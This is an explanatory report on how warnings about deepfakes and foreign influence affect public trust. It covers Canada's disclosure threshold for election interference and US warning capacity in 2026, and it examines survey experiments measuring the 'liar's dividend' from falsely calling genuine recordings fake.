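Governments, platforms and journalists often respond to a threat by warning people about it. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such warnings in two online experiments. Warned participants were more likely to think the political videos they watched were fake, including the real ones, and were no better at telling manipulated videos from real ones.

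*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested three interventions on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong: fact-checks, tips on judging news, and media coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people less likely to believe true ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite five studies in which warnings lowered the credibility of information whether or not it was accurate.

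A warning should be judged by its effect on discernment, the difference between how often people believe true things and how often they believe false ones. Suppose people believe 80 percent of real videos and 40 percent of fakes, and a warning lowers each figure by ten points. Discernment stays at 40 points, but a study that tested only fakes would make the warning look successful.

The balance also depends on the share of videos that are fake. If ten of 1,000 political videos were fake, this warning would prevent one false belief and cause 99 false doubts. The warning could still be worthwhile, because believing a forged accusation against a candidate two days before an election may do more harm than doubting dozens of real clips from rallies. But a campaign that warned people about fakes all year, regardless of how many were circulating, would mostly teach them to doubt real material.

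Warnings about a specific item should do less collateral damage than advice to distrust everything, because they ask people to doubt only that item and tell them why. Results from Hoes and colleagues suggest that such warnings still do some damage, since fact-checks are also specific and they increased doubt about true claims.

### Canada's threshold

Officials who learn of a foreign influence campaign during an election can cause harm by announcing it or by keeping quiet. Canada wrote a rule for this choice in 2019. During an election campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants tells the public if it judges that one incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. It considers how serious the threat is, whether the incidents could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in the intelligence.

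The panel announced nothing during the 2019 or 2021 elections. In 2021 false claims spread on the Chinese messaging service WeChat about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament near Vancouver who had proposed a register of foreign agents. Voters in his district received no official warning. He lost by about 3,500 votes, so about 1,750 people switching sides would have erased the margin. From late 2022, journalists published leaked intelligence about Chinese interference in fragments, often without any account of how reliable it was.

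The government then appointed a judge, Marie-Josée Hogue, to lead a public inquiry. In her first report, in May 2024, she found it reasonably possible that the false claims had affected the result in Chiu's district, but she could not be certain. She also found that interference had not changed which party governed. She thought the loss of public confidence was perhaps the greatest harm Canada had suffered from interference.

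Hogue's final report, in January 2025, criticised the government for communicating poorly and revealing too little. It also examined a June 2024 report in which a committee of parliamentarians said that some of their colleagues were knowingly or half-knowingly helping foreign states. That claim had led to months of speculation about traitors. Hogue found the conduct of a few parliamentarians concerning but saw no evidence of traitors in parliament. She concluded that the committee's findings went further than the intelligence could support.

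Canada's threshold requires officials to judge how an influence campaign is affecting votes while the election is still under way. At that stage, they can often find out who runs an account and how many times its posts were viewed, but not whether the posts are changing votes. A threshold based on attribution and reach would be easier to apply, and it would let officials disclose a small influence campaign and describe it as small.

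During Canada's April 2025 election, a task force of security agencies held regular briefings and described campaigns that fell below the panel's threshold for a public announcement. On April 7, it reported that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese government had spread both positive and negative stories about Mark Carney, the prime minister. It estimated that the stories drew one to three million views but did not estimate their effect on votes. Many of the views may have come from outside Canada, but the figure gave people some idea of scale. The panel made no announcement. Nobody ran a trial, so we don't know whether the briefings preserved trust better than silence would have.

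### Fewer people to give warnings in 2026

The United States entered the 2026 midterms with less capacity to warn people about foreign influence campaigns. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists the cuts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had lost more than 500 people, about 30 percent of its staff, by August 2025, when it announced plans to scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center. The FBI closed the task force that told state officials and social media companies about foreign campaigns. The State Department closed its centre for countering foreign propaganda. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect elections, lost about a third of its workforce.

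The cuts seem to have affected communication more than detection. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but that the channels for passing that information to election officials were at their weakest since 2016. ABC News' *election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026) reports that CISA published its election security plan 40 days before the vote, which election officials considered too late. DiMolfetta reports that states and companies were getting less federal help.

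Others filled part of the gap. States began to build their own networks for sharing warnings (Johnson 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*). Technology companies and independent monitors continued to publish threat reports, and *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler 2026) relies on these to describe how foreign tactics are changing. However, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome 2026) reports a sizeable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials.

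Nobody can say how much the cuts affected the result, because there was no comparable election in which the agencies kept their staff. The speed of individual warnings is easier to compare. In October 2024, federal agencies attributed a fake video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania to Russian operators a day after it appeared. Graphika, a private firm, was just as fast with the false Talarico video in 2026. But it doesn't have the government's intelligence, and a lesser-known candidate might not get the same attention.

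A government can also issue false warnings of interference. News From The States (2026), in *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election*, reports that, before the vote, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees prepared for the possibility that Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results. They wanted to be able to reach leading intelligence officials immediately if he did. A body of experts with a record of even-handed warnings is also useful in that situation, because it can say publicly that it has found no evidence of interference.

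Open Measures' *After the Vote*, by Jared Holt, found many rumours of election fraud online around the midterms, but they faded after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. His later posts casting doubt on voting machines drew little support. The timing suggests that a party leader's words affect belief in a stolen election more than foreign accounts do, although the Democrats' clear victory may also have discouraged the rumours. Evidence can also raise trust in elections, as *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found. It attributes much of the partisan gap in trust to repeated claims of fraud by Trump and his allies.

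One argument for issuing more warnings is that an early answer helps fill the data void in which chatbots repeat a false accusation. The Brennan Center argues that the federal government has a distinct advantage in detecting campaigns, and it wants agencies to alert platforms to those they detect. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubts that the American system can adapt as fast as foreign capabilities are growing.

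The experiments on scepticism weigh against general public alarm but not against private alerts. After a private alert, a platform can remove an account or a county clerk can prepare an answer without making any voter more suspicious. A public warning makes more sense once a false claim is spreading, and it should include the number of people reached and how sure officials are of the source. States could test this advice before 2028. They could randomly assign volunteers to read a general warning, a specific warning with those details or an unrelated notice, and then measure belief in true and false claims, trust in the count and, from public records, whether each person voted.

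## Measuring the liar's dividend

General warnings about fakes create doubt that a politician can use to dismiss a genuine recording. American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in a 2019 law review article on deepfakes. They argued that once people know software can make anyone appear to say anything, they more readily believe a guilty person who calls a real recording fake. The guilty person doesn't have to make a deepfake to benefit.

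Like a vote effect, the liar's dividend is the difference between the support a politician has after falsely claiming that evidence is fake and the support the same politician would have had after a different reply. The measured dividend depends on which reply is used for comparison. Claiming fakery may work better than apologising but no better than saying "I never said that", and only an advantage over that plain denial could be due to deepfakes.

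### Two kinds of false denial

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on the idea and distinguishes two ways a false claim of fakery might work. One is by making the public unsure what is true. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and urged patience. The other is by rallying supporters against an alleged smear. Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, said that tapes of him insulting women and Black people were phony and that his opponents were using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Both men denied evidence that experts had vouched for, and neither needed AI to do so.

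The researchers wrote one reply of each kind. In the uncertainty claim, the politician said that misinformation was now so common that nobody could be sure what was true. In the rallying claim, the politician appealed to loyal supporters and said that "my opponents would say anything to hurt me," as quoted in Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

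### Five survey experiments

The five studies had 15,287 American participants. Each participant read about a real remark by one of four former politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and the Republicans Todd Akin and Tim James. The remarks were insensitive or embarrassing, and most were about race, ethnicity or gender. Both parties had condemned Akin's, a 2012 comment about rape. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active so that the experiment could not affect an election. Afterwards they told participants that the politicians' replies were invented.

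| Study | Date | People | Evidence of the remark | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty claim, rallying claim |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty claim, uncertainty claim with a fact-check; then silence or a rallying claim for a second scandal |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, plain denial, uncertainty claim |
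| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | As in Study 1 |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | As in Study 1 |

Participants then said on a five-point scale whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate. When participants had read about the remark in text, the uncertainty claim raised the combined score by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying claim raised it by 0.21. The largest gain on any single question was 0.26 points in Study 1 and 0.29 in Study 4.

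Schiff and colleagues also report that the claims cut the share of people opposed to the politician from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent in Study 1. This drop of ten or more points in opposition does not mean that support rose by the same amount. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* gives the full distribution of answers, and its figures for Study 4, the largest, show which other answers became more common as opposition fell.

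| Respondent's party | Opposed after silence / uncertainty claim / rallying claim | In support after silence / uncertainty claim / rallying claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the politician's | 33% / 21% / 16% | 23% / 40% / 36% |
| Independent | 58% / 46% / 47% | 11% / 13% / 14% |
| The other party | 87% / 82% / 86% | 3% / 6% / 4% |
| Everyone | 58% / 49% / 49% | 13% / 18% / 17% |

The claims reduced opposition by about nine points but raised support by only four to six, because many former opponents became neutral. Most new supporters came from the politician's own party, about three-quarters of them after the uncertainty claim and about 70 percent after the rallying claim. The sample included only about 200 people from that party per reply, so their 17-point gain after the uncertainty claim could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 26 points.

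The researchers also found significant gains among the other party, and they describe the effect as broad, which it is on their scale. But most of the movement among opponents was from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", which wins few votes. In an election, the dividend measured in these experiments seems to help politicians mainly by keeping their own supporters.

### Video, apologies and plain denials

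Video was harder to deny than text. In Study 1, neither claim raised support among people who had watched the politician make the remark. In Study 4, the uncertainty claim failed again, but the rallying claim raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest growing familiarity with deepfakes as one possible explanation, since the share of people who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent to 8 percent between the two studies. Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterms, when party feeling was strong, and used participants from a different survey company.

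The comparison between text and video is imperfect because the politician's replies differed. After a video, the politician alleged a deepfake, which requires a forger, while after a text the politician only had to say that the story was false. Study 1 also had about 420 people per reply in the video groups, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect on text. It would probably have missed a dividend half as large.

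Study 3 is the most useful for judging how much of the dividend depends on fakes. The uncertainty claim beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.012), while a plain denial did not significantly beat the apology. But the uncertainty claim did not significantly beat the plain denial (difference of 0.06, p = 0.167). Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may gain no more today than they used to. They add that even plain denials may work better now that people distrust so much of what they see, a possibility the experiment couldn't test.

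It is also unclear whether the claims worked by changing what people believed. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. Study 5 used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44 percent when the politician stayed silent to about 35 percent after either claim. Some people may also support a politician for fighting back, whether or not they believe the denial.

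A fact-check seemed to remove the gain in support. In Study 2 the uncertainty claim raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but when a non-partisan organisation then confirmed that the politician had made the remark, the effect was −0.01. The 0.08 gain was only borderline significant, so there was little to remove, and the difference between the two results was also borderline. Everyone in the fact-check group also read the fact-check immediately. Fewer than 2 percent of participants opened the extra material on spotting fakes at the end of the survey, which suggests that few would look for a fact-check on their own.

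### What the researchers predicted

Schiff and colleagues registered their main predictions in February 2021, before collecting the data. Several of those predictions failed, which is a good reason to take the successful ones more seriously.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims of fakery raise support | Held for text, and in one of four tests for video |
| The gain is smaller for video | Held in Study 1; in Study 4 only for the uncertainty claim |
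| The uncertainty claim lowers belief in the scandal, mostly among people in the political middle | Lower belief only in Study 5, and no clear concentration in the middle |
| The rallying claim works mostly on the politician's strong partisans | Largest in the politician's own party, but significant in every group |
| The claims lower trust in the media | No change compared with silence |

They registered the comparisons with a fact-check, an apology and a plain denial later, as open questions, but still before the studies that tested them. They had planned to pool text with video, and the two kinds of claim with each other, in the main analysis, but separated them after reviewers asked for more clarity. They also published the pooled results.

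### From a survey to a scandal

All five studies measured support within minutes of a single claim, before an opponent or reporter could respond or another recording could surface. In a real scandal, voters would hear the denial many times, along with the replies to it. The effect could fade or build up, but no one has followed participants over time. The studies also used retired politicians and old remarks. Voters may defend a current leader more fiercely, or they may already know the leader too well to change their minds.

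The claims added about five points of support in Study 4. If their effect shrank outside a survey as much as that of persuasive advertisements, roughly 0.7 points would remain if 14 percent of the effect survived, and 0.05 points if 1 percent did. A denial may keep more of its effect than an advertisement, because people pay attention to scandals and journalists repeat the denial for free. A well-known politician also seldom has trouble reaching people, which is the weak point of most influence campaigns.

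*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) retested the video result with 182 people in Germany. Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

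That effect is far larger than anything in the American studies, but it is probably inflated. No politician in the experiment stayed silent, so the effect may come mostly from the damage done by admitting to being drunk at work. The study's own analysis supports this explanation, since the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Slurred speech is also unusually easy to blame on editing, because slowing down a genuine clip is enough to make a sober person sound drunk. And the participants, mostly students, were judging foreign politicians they could not vote for, in a foreign language.

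Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, and Schiff and colleagues finished theirs in 2022. No published experiment seems to have repeated the video test on people who are used to the AI video of 2025 and 2026. Such a test should use current politicians and include silence, an apology, a plain denial and a claim that the video is fake.

Research on forged videos suggests that the liar's dividend may be limited, even if people become more willing to believe that a video is fake. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician and fact-checks reduced the harm. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which fact-checks did not repair all the damage. If a fake video still hurts a politician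 after viewers learn that it is fake, a genuine one will probably still do harm when viewers are wrongly persuaded that it is fake.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

A real case counts as a liar's dividend only if the recording is genuine, the person who called it fake knew that, and the claim helped them. Most news reports establish at most that the recording is genuine.

| Person and date | Evidence about the recording | Evidence of a benefit |
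|---|---|---|
| Mubarak Ardol, Sudan, July 2023 | Investigations found it genuine | Very few commenters believed him |
| Donald Trump, September 2025 | His own team had indicated that it was real | Nobody measured it |
| Nafisa Fai, Oregon, 2026 | A news outlet retracted its claim of a deepfake | Nobody measured it |
| Karen Bass, Los Angeles, December 2026 | Only her statement that it is fake | Cannot yet be judged |

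Ardol, a Sudanese politician, said that AI had produced a leaked conversation in which he and others discussed the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded the 105 most-liked comments on his statement. Two trusted the statement and 96 did not. Some commenters pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not yet imitate, while others already distrusted him. Popular comments under a post are a poor sample of voters, but they are easy to collect and show how people reacted to an actual denial.

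An Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-made political video, describes a video of items being thrown from the White House. Trump called it AI-generated after his team had indicated it was real. The video's content was trivial, but the case is a clear example of a head of state claiming that a real video was fake.

The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) reports a case from the 2026 campaign in which the Oregon Journalism Project retracted a story calling a viral video of Fai, a county commissioner and candidate, a deepfake. The video showed an upside-down American flag behind her at an event in Minnesota. The image that the outlet had published, which someone had given it, turned out to be the manipulated one. The case shows that journalists can spread a false claim of fakery in good faith, so the claim may help a candidate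 who told no lie.

Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, may well be right that a circulating clip of her voice is an AI-generated fake. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) includes her statement but no test of the audio, so a careful researcher would leave the case unresolved. A series of leaked recordings in Zimbabwe is also unresolved. Mbofana (2026), in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, writes that the prominent people implicated almost always blame AI, but he doesn't establish which recordings are genuine. Talarico's denial should be counted separately because he was telling the truth about a forged video.

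### Measuring the benefit outside surveys

Schiff and colleagues' Political Deepfakes Incidents Database tracks the targets and spread of political deepfakes (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). Measuring the liar's dividend would instead require a list of all damaging recordings of politicians, including those that nobody denied. For each recording, researchers would note the response (a claim of fakery, a plain denial, an apology or silence), who gave it and when, and whether the recording was genuine, fake or unresolved.

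Researchers should judge whether a recording is authentic separately from whether its words are accurate. Walker reports that Ken Paxton's campaign ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico delivered remarks based on the real Talarico's statements, with some of the wording changed. Talarico could truthfully have called the video fake even where the quotations were accurate.

Because some cases are unresolved, the share of false claims can only be given as a range. If a register held 40 claims of fakery, of which 10 concerned genuine recordings, 18 concerned fakes and 12 were unresolved, between 25 and 55 percent of the claims would be false. Researchers would need to recheck the verdicts after some months, since the first published verdict in Oregon was wrong.

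The next step is to compare scandals in which a politician falsely called a recording fake with similar scandals in which the politician made no such claim. Researchers could measure coverage by counting the articles about each scandal in its first two weeks and the share that treat the recording's authenticity as an open question. They could measure support by comparing polls from before and after the scandal. If support fell by an average of three points after a false claim and five points in similar scandals without one, the apparent dividend would be two points.

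That two-point difference could be misleading. Politicians are more likely to claim fakery when the recording is blurry, when their supporters are loyal or when no witness was present, and each of these would limit the damage even without the claim. The sample would also need to be large. If the change in support varies between scandals with a standard deviation of four points, reliably detecting a two-point dividend takes about 63 scandals of each kind, which might take a single country many years to accumulate.

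Pollsters could get an answer sooner by running an experiment during an ongoing scandal. They would describe the recording to all respondents, show the politician's real denial to a random half, and then ask everyone about their support. This requires no invented replies, and it measures support for a current politician among the people who can vote. Many respondents would already have heard the denial, which would shrink the measured effect, so the survey should begin within a day or so.

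### Why more denials need not mean more benefit

The total benefit to liars is the number of claims of fakery, multiplied by the share that are false and by the average gain from each false one. Counting claims measures only the first of these. If politicians make 20 such claims in one year, half of them false, and each false one saves two points of support, the total benefit is 20 points. If they make 100 claims a few years later, 30 of them false, and each false one saves half a point, the total benefit falls to 15 points even though the number of claims has risen fivefold.

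The share of "it's AI" claims that are false could fall because there are more fakes for innocent people to deny. Politicians may also say "it's AI" where they would once have said "I never said that", though Study 3 gives little reason to think the new wording helps them much. They may keep using it without evidence that it works.

A guilty person gains less from calling a genuine recording fake as more guilty people do it, unless fakes become more common at the same time. Suppose 20 percent of damaging recordings are fake, every innocent person calls the fake a fake, and 30 percent of guilty people say the same of a genuine recording. A listener who knows only this should be about 45 percent confident that a disputed recording is fake. If 90 percent of guilty people make the claim, that confidence should drop to about 22 percent. Listeners don't calculate this, but Ardol's commenters had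 plainly learned to discount what he said.

### Proving that a recording is genuine

Labels on AI-made material do little to stop a politician from dismissing a genuine recording as fake. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies from August 2, 2026, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Several companies also put hidden watermarks in what their systems produce. But a politician can say that the forger ignored the law or removed the watermark, so a missing label doesn't prove that a recording is genuine.

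Detection software can also support a politician's false claim that a genuine video is fake. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine videos, a politician who tries all five has a 23 percent chance that at least one will flag the video.

A digital signature instead helps identify genuine recordings. A camera or phone attaches it when it makes the recording, and anyone can check later whether the file has changed. In the earlier example, a listener should be 45 percent confident that a disputed recording is fake. If three-quarters of genuine recordings carried a signature that forgers couldn't copy, the listener could dismiss any claim that a signed recording was fake. But the listener's confidence that a disputed recording without a signature was fake should rise to about 77 percent, because fewer genuine recordings would be unsigned.

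Signatures on recordings would reduce the overall benefit of false denials. Across all the genuine recordings that guilty people dispute, average confidence that they are fake would fall from 45 percent to about 19 percent. But the remaining benefit would go to people caught on old phones, in secretly taped calls or by whistleblowers who strip identifying data from a file to protect themselves. Many political scandals begin with such recordings. A register of denials should therefore note whether each recording carried a signature, so that researchers can see whether politicians stop disputing signed recordings and whether disputing unsigned ones becomes more effective.
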